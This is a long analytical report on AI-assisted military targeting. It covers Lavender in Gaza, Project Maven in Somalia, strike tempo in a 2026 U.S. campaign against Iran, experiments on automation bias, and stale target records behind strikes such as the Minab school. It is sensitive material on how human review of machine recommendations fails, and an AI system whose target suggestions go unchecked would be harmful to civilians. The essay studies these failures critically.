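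Even a very accurate program can produce many wrong names when it searches a whole population. Suppose it scores a million adults, of whom 30,000 belong to an armed group, and marks 90 percent of the members and only 1 percent of everyone else. The list then has 27,000 members and 9,700 other people, so more than a quarter of the names are wrong. To reduce the share of wrong names to 10 percent, the program could mark only about 0.3 percent of non-members. Lowering the score needed to be listed, in order to get more targets, would add wrong names faster than right ones, because the clearest cases are already on the list.

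The Israeli military rejected much of this account. It told the Guardian that it did not use an AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives" or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said Lavender was a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces could attack. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and check that an attack would be lawful.

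A week later, the Guardian published a recording of a 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University that is hard to reconcile with the first part of that denial. In it, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described starting with known militants and using machine learning to find others like them. The software ranked people, and staff set a threshold. The officer said the unit had used the method in Gaza in May 2021 and that people, not the software, made the decisions.

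In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike on a militant, even a junior one. This supports what Abraham's sources had told him about the limits on civilian deaths. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of May 2025. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so the named fighters made up about 17 percent of the total. The Israeli military disputed the figures. The comparison cannot confirm Lavender's error rate, because some dead fighters were probably missing from the database and many of the deaths had nothing to do with Lavender.

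There is good evidence that Israel used software to score people as possible militants. The figures of 10 percent and 20 seconds are less certain, because they come from anonymous officers and Israel has not released the records that could confirm or refute them.

### The case that better identification saves lives

Supporters of these systems argue that people make terrible mistakes without them. In one case Manson describes, American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to see him. When the team later ran the same video through Maven, the software detected him in under a second. Spotting a civilian that much sooner makes it much easier for a crew to call off an attack.

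A Maven team member made a similar argument about the American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. The strike did not involve Maven, and the team member argued that the ten would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the technology. Software might have helped, because the Air Force's investigation found that a child was visible on the video about two minutes before the strike. But the staff had already watched the target, an aid worker, for hours and wrongly concluded that he was preparing an attack. Software that correctly labelled him as a man beside a car would not have fixed that mistake.

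A 2019 case in Syria supports the opposite concern. American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha when Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that the attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The American military rejected his account and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat was telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people fatally misjudged who was in it.

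More accurate strikes can kill more civilians in total if the number of strikes rises enough. Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes that kill an average of 0.4 civilians each, or 40 people. If better identification halves the average to 0.2 but faster targeting allows 300 strikes, the total rises to 60. Supporters would reply that the extra strikes might end the war sooner, which is possible but very hard to test.

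### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, Shabibi tried to measure Maven's effect on civilians in an analysis for The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm. Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by American special forces, in December 2017. Shabibi compared the strikes attributed to American forces in the two years before and the two years after that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the counts in the first, second and fourth rows below. The third row follows from them.

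| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If the average number of civilians killed per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, 35 more than in the earlier period. The other 19 extra deaths came from the higher average per strike. The change in the share of harmful strikes is less certain. About 9 of 64 strikes were harmful in the earlier period, compared with just over 30 of 153 in the later one, and a difference that large would appear by chance roughly a quarter of the time even if the risk had not changed.

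The rules for strikes also changed in March 2017, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities." Until then, forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes alone could explain more strikes and more deaths per strike. They also make the comparison less clear, because the "before" period includes about eight months under the new rules.

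Maven's arrival date is a poor guide to when people began using it. Kraus writes that the operators in Somalia found the first version useless, disconnected it, and took Maven up again only after a contractor who understood their work came to help. The early algorithms cannot have caused strikes while they were disconnected, yet the "after" period includes that time.

The way civilian harm was counted may also have changed. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. Airwars then took over the work, and its nine-month review found significantly more reported civilian harm than earlier counts had (Airwars, 2020). The review covered the whole campaign since 2007, which should have made the two periods more comparable, but evidence of older deaths is often harder to recover.

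The comparison therefore cannot show that Maven caused the extra deaths, and Shabibi does not claim that it does. The article calls it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role while the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The figures also don't show that Maven made strikes safer, though it may have prevented some deaths that the looser rules would otherwise have caused. Palantir told The Intercept that its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war.

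A better test would compare strikes made under the same rules with and without Maven. Researchers would need to know whether a Maven detection led to each strike, what the analysts changed and who was later found to have died. But Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reports that the United States may not be recording whether it used AI in individual strikes.

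## Tempo and the time left for human checking

Most of the new targeting software saves time. People still have to judge whether each target is what it appears to be, and a faster computer does not help them study a picture faster. How their headquarters uses the time saved determines whether they have more or less time for this judgment.

### The argument for speed

The usual argument for speed comes from John Boyd, a U.S. Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot who began setting out his ideas in the 1970s. Boyd described combat as a contest between two loops. Each side observes what is happening, orients itself by working out what the observations mean, decides what to do and acts. Its action changes the situation, so it must observe again. If one side completes this "OODA loop" faster, its opponent keeps responding to a situation that no longer exists. Even Americans for Responsible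 Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which calls for urgent attention to military autonomy, accepts that AI can give a force this advantage.

Suppose a mobile missile launcher stops in a field for 40 minutes. If a staff cuts the time it needs to find, identify and strike the launcher from 50 minutes to 35, it can hit the launcher before it leaves. Cutting the time further, to 5 minutes, is usually worth less, although the strike might then destroy the launcher before it fires. The staff could instead use some of those 30 minutes to check that the vehicle is a launcher.

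Jim Storr, a retired British Army officer, has objected that military forces do not go round John Boyd's observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop, but observe and act continuously and decide only now and then. Boyd gave the most weight to orientation, which popular versions of the theory tend to neglect in favour of speed. If a staff misreads the situation, working faster only makes it act on the mistake sooner.

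The theory also fits some enemies better than others. A fighter pilot has to respond to every turn an opponent makes, but a government that wants to frighten shipping companies can wait a week and then attack one tanker.

### Where the delay goes

Kessel Run's reported saving of about five and a half hours would shorten the 72-hour air tasking cycle by less than 8 percent. Software that did the same steps instantly would shorten it by only 11 percent. Even then, the order would come out earlier only if the rest of the staff had been waiting for those steps and not for something else, such as an ally's answer.

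The gain can be larger against a target that appears during the day's flying. In the invented case of the launcher in the valley, 36 minutes passed between the first radar contact and the release of the bomb. Officers spent nine of those minutes on checks and choosing an aircraft. The other 27 went on identifying the launcher, finding it again after it drove behind a ridge, and flying to it. If software had cut the nine minutes to one, the sequence would have taken 28 minutes, or 22 percent less.

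Speeding up one step also sends more work to the next. Suppose image recognition lets analysts nominate 60 targets an hour, but the officers who approve them can check only 40. After six hours, 120 targets are waiting, and the last one will wait another three hours. The headquarters can add officers, let some targets go out of date, or spend less time on each. Spending less time is the easiest choice, and it makes the headquarters look faster. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), an essay by a scholar who served as a naval intelligence officer, describes the same pressure on a larger scale, where forces that see farther and hit faster have far more information to process.

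Official claims about speed rarely specify which step became faster. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that the Maven Smart System and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds." The same *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) says that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East fell "from weeks to hours." Both claims could be true if the software takes seconds to do something alone, such as combining reports, and several headquarters take hours to agree. In that case, the hours are the better guide to how fast the command can act.

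### Checking a thousand targets in a day

The 1,000 targets struck on the first day of the war on Iran average one every 86 seconds. If an analyst spends 30 minutes reviewing each target, the reviews take 500 hours. That requires about 21 analysts working around the clock, or 63 people on eight-hour shifts. They would be busy 99 percent of the time, so one difficult target would start a queue. If half the targets arrived within six hours, the headquarters would need 42 analysts working at once during that period.

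These numbers are manageable for a large headquarters, and they become very small if each review is short. Israeli officers described spending 20 seconds on each name from Lavender. At that rate, one person could review 1,000 targets in under six hours. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) think the early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept.

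Staffs prepare most opening-day targets in advance, so the figure of 86 seconds describes the pace of the strikes, not the time available to review each target. At half an hour per target, one analyst working five hours a day could review 1,000 targets in 100 working days. But early checks go out of date, and press reports attribute the first-day strike on a school in Minab to old intelligence.

Later in the campaign, more of the work came at short notice. According to the news site LatestLY, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets struck by 8 April had emerged during the fighting. That is about 105 a day, or one every 14 minutes. Two or three analysts working at any one time could give each target half an hour. But a launcher may leave before the half-hour is up, and adding analysts does little to shorten the review of a single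 target.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, believes the time for review has become far too short. "The consequence is that mistakes will be made," he told O'Connor (2026) for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. He gave no figures for how long reviews took in Iran.

Automation could also improve the checking. If analysts used to spend only 3 percent of their time on analysis, as Project Maven's former head said, a 30-minute job included less than a minute of analysis. If software did all the collecting and the analyst then spent five minutes on analysis, the target would get over five times as much analysis in a sixth of the time. This is the best argument for automating the work, but it depends on the headquarters still giving analysts those five minutes when the queue grows.

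### How errors multiply

A simple formula shows why more targets and less checking make a bad combination:

wrong strikes = nominations × share that are wrong × share of the wrong ones that reviewers miss

The figures below are invented.

| Nominations | Share wrong | Share of wrong ones missed | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 20% | 4 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 20% | 40 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 50% | 100 |

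If nominations rise from 1,000 to 10,000 a day and the checking stays as good, wrong strikes rise from four to 40. If reviewers start to miss half the errors, wrong strikes rise to 100. Reviewers might well miss that many, because the 21 analysts who could spend half an hour on each of 1,000 targets in a day would have three minutes for each of 10,000. If they did, the developers would have to cut the share of wrong nominations from 2 percent to 0.08 percent to get back to four wrong strikes.

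A second reviewer helps only if that person checks independently. Two independent reviewers who each miss half the errors will together miss a quarter, which would reduce the 100 wrong strikes to 50. The total stays at 100 if the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and trusts it, or if both consult the same outdated record. Stricter checking can also lead reviewers to reject correct nominations. If they reject 5 percent of the 9,800 correct ones, the force will leave 490 real targets alone, and some of those may be missiles about to launch.

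Nobody outside the military can put real numbers into this formula for Iran. In a Senate hearing, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand cited a New York Times count of 22 schools and 17 medical facilities damaged in the bombing, according to Northwestern University's Medill journalism school. Those 39 sites equal 0.3 percent of 13,000 targets. That percentage is not an error rate, because strikes on legitimate targets nearby could have damaged some of the sites, and the count leaves out homes and other places that forces may have attacked by mistake.

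Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths had often come "from false assumptions that go unchallenged." He warned that AI that only copies existing tasks could speed up such errors. He was less concerned about whether a person or a machine made the decision than about whether anyone checked the results afterwards. He said militaries rarely ask developers for features that prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them.

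### Experiments on automation bias

The share of errors that reviewers miss depends partly on automation bias. In a 1999 experiment on this bias, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had participants monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with help from a computer that was usually right. When the computer failed to flag an event, the people using it were more likely to miss the event than people who had no computer. Some also followed the computer's wrong advice when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

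In 2004 Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, applied this research to time-critical targeting, in which operators choose or redirect weapons within minutes. She warned that a computer's recommendation could discourage operators from looking for evidence against it.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger test in 2022, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they saw ten partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds each. In most rounds, after answering, they received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much. Those with the least experience were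 slightly wary of it, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where careful checking could reveal the right answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the comparison group.

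Those percentages understate the problem because they include trials in which the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI, the estimates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. Training may explain the cadets' better result, but the study could not establish this. The cadets had also scored 77 percent in practice, while the public scored 52 percent, little better than guessing between two answers.

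Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. The researchers treat this as distrust of algorithms, but they count advice as followed only if the person changed an answer. The published totals suggest that the 45 percent includes many trials in which the person's answer was already right.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reported a much worse result for simulated decisions to kill. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say from memory which it had been. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, after which they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded participants beforehand that mistakes could kill children, and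 the robot told them that it could be wrong.

| | Laboratory test, 135 people | Online test, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the online test, people's accuracy fell from well above chance to below chance. When the robot agreed with them, their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, even though its agreement was uninformative. An officer may feel similarly reassured when software agrees with an analyst's guess.

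The results differ so much from the West Point study's partly because the tasks differed. Kahn's participants could compare the aircraft with a guide, whereas Holbrook's had only a memory of an image they saw for two-thirds of a second. Holbrook's figures also cover only cases where the robot disagreed. Neither task resembled real targeting, and Holbrook's participants were not soldiers. Still, an officer who sees only a label and a map reference is more like Holbrook's participants than Kahn's.

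Other research gives some reason to expect professionals to do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews thirteen results, of which nine showed automation bias and four did not. The evidence for bias was much weaker when experts did tasks like those in their own jobs. Many of the other studies used paid online workers, who had little reason to check the advice carefully. Officers have a much stronger reason, but they may also be tired and short of time.

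People may also trust a machine's facts more than its moral judgement. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of ethical decisions in military settings, participants often doubted that a robot adviser understood right and wrong, and none described following it blindly. These self-reports are weaker evidence than Holbrook's, because people may not notice how much advice has influenced them.

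### What might reduce the bias

The most effective designs make people engage with the software's answer and verify it independently, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite. In targeting, the software could show the analyst the video and the date of each report along with the label. If the software's explanations are too simple or too demanding, they can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

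Another method is to make people think before they see the computer's answer, or to show the answer only on request. Holbrook and colleagues cite a study in which such measures reduced overtrust among people planning healthy meals. They suggest that this could also help with decisions to kill, but did not test it. Their own participants committed to an answer before hearing the robot's, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Making officers answer first is therefore unlikely to be enough if they cannot go back to the evidence.

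Training may also help. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when told that the adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6 percent when told that testing was unfinished. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible if the description is true. In the experiment, the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right, so a misleading test certificate could lead careful officers to trust a bad system.

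Better software can make reviewers less careful. People make more automation-bias errors with a computer that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies, according to a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera. Suppose developers cut the share of wrong nominations from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, and reviewers become less careful as a result, missing 60 percent of errors instead of 20 percent. Out of 10,000 nominations, wrong strikes would fall from 40 to 30, but they would have fallen to 10 if reviewers had still missed only 20 percent of errors.

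Most of these remedies take time, which conflicts with the demand for speed. Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, a U.S. Air Force officer who welcomes the faster kill chain, argues in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) that analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendation. To do that, they need enough time to check whether their doubts are justified.

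Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 said that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). The hearing, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), included testimony from Feldstein and a representative of the campaign group Human Rights Watch. The group's June statement, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), had called for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions and proposed keeping the speed and scale of operations within what people can mentally handle.

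Commanders answer that AI supports the kill chain and does not control it, as one of them did in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*. The distinction matters legally and in practice, because a person can still refuse. But Holbrook's participants also made every final decision themselves. A universal speed limit would be hard to set, since a military runway needs much less checking than a block of flats. A minimum review time for each type of target would be easier to enforce, though staff could let the time pass without checking anything.

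### The pace of the air campaign against Iran

U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM) published running totals for the U.S. campaign, Operation Epic Fury, which show how the pace changed. The figure for the second day comes from WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*. The later figures come from three CENTCOM fact sheets published in 2026, *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days*, *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* and the 6 April *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet*.

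| Period | Total by the end | New targets per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | More than 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Day 2 | More than 1,250 | About 250 |
| Days 3–13 | About 6,000 | About 430 |
| Days 14–29 | More than 11,000 | About 310 |
| Days 30–38 | More than 13,000 | About 220 |

The daily rates are approximate because CENTCOM rounded its totals. O'Connor dates the 13,000 figure to the one-month mark, which is slightly too early. CENTCOM's count on 1 April was just over 12,300, according to Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* (2026).

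A long list of targets prepared in advance could explain the sharp fall after the first day. The rate then recovered before declining again. If finding targets had been the main limit, better software should have kept the pace up, unless the remaining targets were much harder to find. Crews may also have needed rest, weapons may have run low, or commanders may have run out of targets worth attacking. The totals do not show which of these explanations apply.

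### Whether speed brought victory

On 1 March President Trump said the war with Iran would last "four to five weeks" at most (Boot, 2026, *Trump's Iran Deal Has Collapsed, Leaving the U.S. With Few Good Options*). His aims ranged from destroying Iran's ballistic missile capabilities to preventing it from ever having a nuclear weapon, according to *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (Sullivan, 2026).

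Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that his forces had achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days. In the U.S. Department of War's *Centcom Commander Says Epic Fury Crippled Iran, Enhanced Military Partnerships*, he says the main result was weakening Iran's ability to threaten the region. He also said American forces had destroyed more than 90 percent of Iran's 8,000 naval mines, which would leave fewer than 800. According to CBS News' *CENTCOM chief tells senators Iran's hold on Strait of Hormuz has weakened*, he acknowledged that Iran could still threaten ships.

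By mid-June the two sides had a preliminary peace deal. It collapsed in July after Iran attacked merchant ships near the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow sea passage out of the Persian Gulf. The United States bombed Iran's southern coast for 13 consecutive nights. Two sources told Axios that Cooper then advised stopping because the bombing had reached the limit of its effectiveness (*Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing*, Axios, 2026). Trump paused the strikes on 24 July.

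O'Connor writes that Cooper had reported the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted." Ynetnews' *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026) makes clear that this was the list for the limited July campaign. About 20 percent of the targets identified during Epic Fury remained. If the 13,000 already struck were the other 80 percent, about 3,250 were left. Cooper said that attacking them would mean returning to major combat, and that without a decision to do so there was no point in continuing the smaller campaign.

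The military was also worried about its stocks of interceptors, the missiles that shoot down incoming missiles and drones. Caine privately warned that a shortage could make it harder to protect American forces and their allies. Faster targeting could solve this problem only by destroying Iranian launchers before they fired.

In late November, nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and some oil tankers using the strait. Feldstein told O'Connor that "leaders have conflated speed/scale with military victory." The defence scholar John Arquilla goes further and argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) that strategic air power had failed again, even with help from AI.

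Cooper's claim is about damage to Iran's forces, which was probably severe, while these critics are largely asking whether that damage brought the political result Trump wanted. By November it had not. Speed may still have been useful, since a slower campaign might have left Iran with more missiles and mines, and software did not choose the war aims. But the number of targets struck is poor evidence of success, for much the same reason as the Seventh Air Force's count of trucks in Laos was.

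Air forces ran out of good targets long before they had AI. O'Connor compares Cooper's advice with remarks by General Curtis LeMay during the Korean War and by Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld during the war in Afghanistan. Software that finds and approves targets faster can cause a commander to run out of good targets sooner, and the commander still has to decide what to do next.

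## When the target record is wrong

Even an unhurried check of a target can fail if the target record is wrong, because everyone who relies on the record can approve the wrong building in good faith. In 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of a wrong location. In 2026 an American missile almost certainly destroyed a school in the Iranian city of Minab because of an old record. In 2015 the record for a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, was right, but the crew who fired on the hospital did not have it.

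The main safeguard against such mistakes is the no-strike list, which records places that forces must not attack, such as hospitals, schools, places of worship and embassies. Staff compare the coordinates of each proposed target with the list. This works only if the list has the correct location for the protected place and staff check it before anyone fires.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

NATO was bombing Yugoslavia to force its troops out of Kosovo. On the night of 7 May 1999, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring about 20 people. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, about 300 metres away. Thomas Pickering, an American under secretary of state, explained the mistake to the Chinese government in June,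 and George Tenet, the director of the CIA, did so to Congress in July.

The CIA had proposed the target. Its officers knew the directorate's street address, 2 Bulevar Umetnosti, but none of their three maps showed the building. One officer therefore estimated its position from known addresses on parallel streets.

Suppose number 10 on one street is 200 metres from a river and number 30 is 600 metres from it. The numbers rise by one every 20 metres, so number 2 should be 40 metres from the river. If the numbering on the next street starts 300 metres further along, the same calculation there gives a position 300 metres from the right building. A soldier searching on foot would soon notice the mistake, but a satellite-guided bomb flies to the coordinates it is given. Tenet told Congress that the method was completely unsuitable for precision targeting.

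Staff then searched several databases for protected sites near the estimated position. The embassy had moved there in 1996, but the databases still had its old address in another part of the city, so the search did not find it. American officials had visited the new building several times, but nobody had entered its location in the targeting databases.

The later reviews did not correct the error. Reviewers considered whether the directorate was worth bombing and what the bombs might do to its neighbours, but they took its location as given. The databases they consulted held the coordinates from the CIA's proposal, so the check was circular and several approvals rested on one officer's estimate.

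Another intelligence officer suspected that the directorate was in a different building nearby and told working-level colleagues in the military. These doubts never reached anyone senior enough to stop the attack, and the target stayed on the list. According to Tenet, nobody involved suspected that the building was an embassy. Even so, the officer's suspicion that it was the wrong building was reason enough to check.

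China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident. In October 1999 the Observer in London and the Danish newspaper Politiken reported that NATO had attacked the embassy deliberately because it was relaying Yugoslav military signals. American and British officials denied the report. The official explanation is detailed, and the CIA later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others over the mistake, but the explanation comes almost entirely from the US government, which carried out the bombing.

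### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, killing at least 42 people. The charity had sent the hospital's coordinates to the American military a few days earlier, and the hospital was on the no-strike list.

The military's investigation, published the following April, found that the crew had taken off in a hurry without a full briefing or the no-strike list. A communications failure then kept headquarters from sending updates to the aircraft. The crew were looking for a building that Taliban fighters had taken, about 400 metres from the hospital. The coordinates they were given led them to an open field, so they searched for something that matched a spoken description and chose the hospital. About a minute before firing, they radioed the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters. Staff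 there could consult the no-strike list, but nobody noticed that the coordinates matched an entry on it.

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) attributes the crew's mistake partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to read ambiguous facts as support for what one already believes. The hospital was already in the database, so a more complete one would not have helped the crew.

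### The school in Minab and its target record

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school occupied a building that had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite pictures show how it changed. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) dates the wall between the school and the base to 2015, and the school's separate entrances to 2015 or early 2016. A play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, adds that the watchtowers came down and the walls were painted blue and pink. The school also had an online presence for years.

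The Guard still used the buildings next door. According to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), the school was one of more than 30 with the same name that served families close to the Guard or other state bodies, though it also took local children. Those ties did not make the school a lawful target.

The American target record did not reflect these changes. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs a database of thousands of possible targets. Each has a number and an organisation responsible for keeping its entry current. Someone familiar with the process told The Washington Post that either the DIA or CENTCOM's intelligence staff was probably responsible for this site's entry. It is still unclear how the building was listed. One of the newspaper's sources said it was listed as a factory, while later reports said a naval facility.

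At least one analyst noticed the change. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising press reports, dates the analyst's note to 2019. The analyst entered it in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, so the target developers did not see it. Other staff reviewed the site several times in later years, but none updated the database. An American official told the Associated Press that the target developers had not known the building was a school.

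The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

A small rate of change produces many errors if nobody updates the records. Suppose that each year 0.2 percent of the military sites in a database become schools, clinics or homes. After seven years, about 1.4 percent of the entries will be wrong. If a force then strikes 1,000 sites from the database, about 14 will no longer be military. The 0.2 percent rate is invented, but the example shows why a list built up over decades needs continual checking even if every entry was correct at first.

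### How the strike got through the approvals

Two people briefed on the preliminary inquiry told CNN that CENTCOM officers created the coordinates for the attack from the old DIA information (KSL, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*). A target like this normally goes to military lawyers and then to a three-star commander or someone more senior. It is not publicly known who approved this one. A legal review would have been little protection, since a lawyer who reads that a building is a naval facility has no obvious reason to object to attacking it.

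American procedure includes an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but public reports have not established whether it asked for vetting. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting before the first day of a campaign.

Reviewers also normally take a last look at a planned target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). If they see something odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite pictures. But a reviewer who looks only at a recent picture may just see the expected group of buildings beside a naval base, because the new walls and entrances stand out only next to an older picture.

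The most serious allegation, made by CNN's sources in July, is that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), these alerts were part of the platform staff used to develop targets and told them to verify the information again. KEYT reported that two of the sources said the commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency," in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war.

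On the morning of 28 February, after hearing that Tehran was being bombed, teachers phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. Many children were still waiting when the missiles came. Just Security reports that three missiles hit the school compound, and that the second struck a prayer room where the principal had moved pupils for safety. The Associated Press could not confirm how many hit the school itself. If several did, investigators need to establish whether anyone could have called off the later ones after the first explosion.

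Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base next door. The United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks, and Israel said it had no part in the strike.

### The deaths and the unpublished inquiry

Reported death tolls differ. Iranian state media first reported about 150 deaths and later 168. CNN cited a state media figure of at least 168 children and 14 teachers, while Iranian authorities gave the New York Times a total of at least 175. Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths.

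Airwars's count is probably the most reliable because it is based on names. Its researchers identified 157 of the dead, of whom 123 were children aged 13 or younger. The 34 adults included 26 school staff and five parents. Airwars puts the death toll between 157 and 168.

Admiral Cooper ordered an inquiry. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that the inquiry had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible and had used outdated data. The White House had promised the day before that the Pentagon would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA. A general from outside CENTCOM then led the formal investigation and submitted the findings in April, but CENTCOM continued to review them. In late June President Trump said he had not read the report and "I don't think it was us."

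Twenty-five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to the Pentagon on 13 July, asking for the complete investigation and a public version within a week. O'Connor reported on 26 November that the Pentagon still had not released its findings. On 6 December Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, mentioned in *Minab school massacre lawsuit sparks call for justice* (2026) that a lawsuit had been filed over the strike. By contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after the 2021 Kabul drone strike.

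The delay also affects what the military can learn. CNN's sources, cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, said that CENTCOM let investigators interview only a few officers while other commanders were still planning strikes on Iran. By early July, nobody had ordered the full intelligence assessment that usually follows a notable strike. One source said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted the president. Another said the assessment was delayed because it could not run alongside an independent inquiry. A Defense Department official said only that the investigation was continuing.

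### Four explanations for the strike

Most accounts agree that the record was out of date, but they differ on why nobody caught the error and who or what deserves most of the blame.

Albergotti's sources blame the people who gathered and reviewed the intelligence. For their error to be the main cause, human analysts must have produced the bad entry, and human reviewers must have passed it without checking the building's current use. The evidence for both is good. The entry appears to predate the war by years, and officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably "human error in wartime" and not new technology.

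Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it could have compared the pictures or searched the internet. A search might well have worked, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. But nobody is known to have run such a check, and software that could have found the school would have helped only if someone had used it to check this building.

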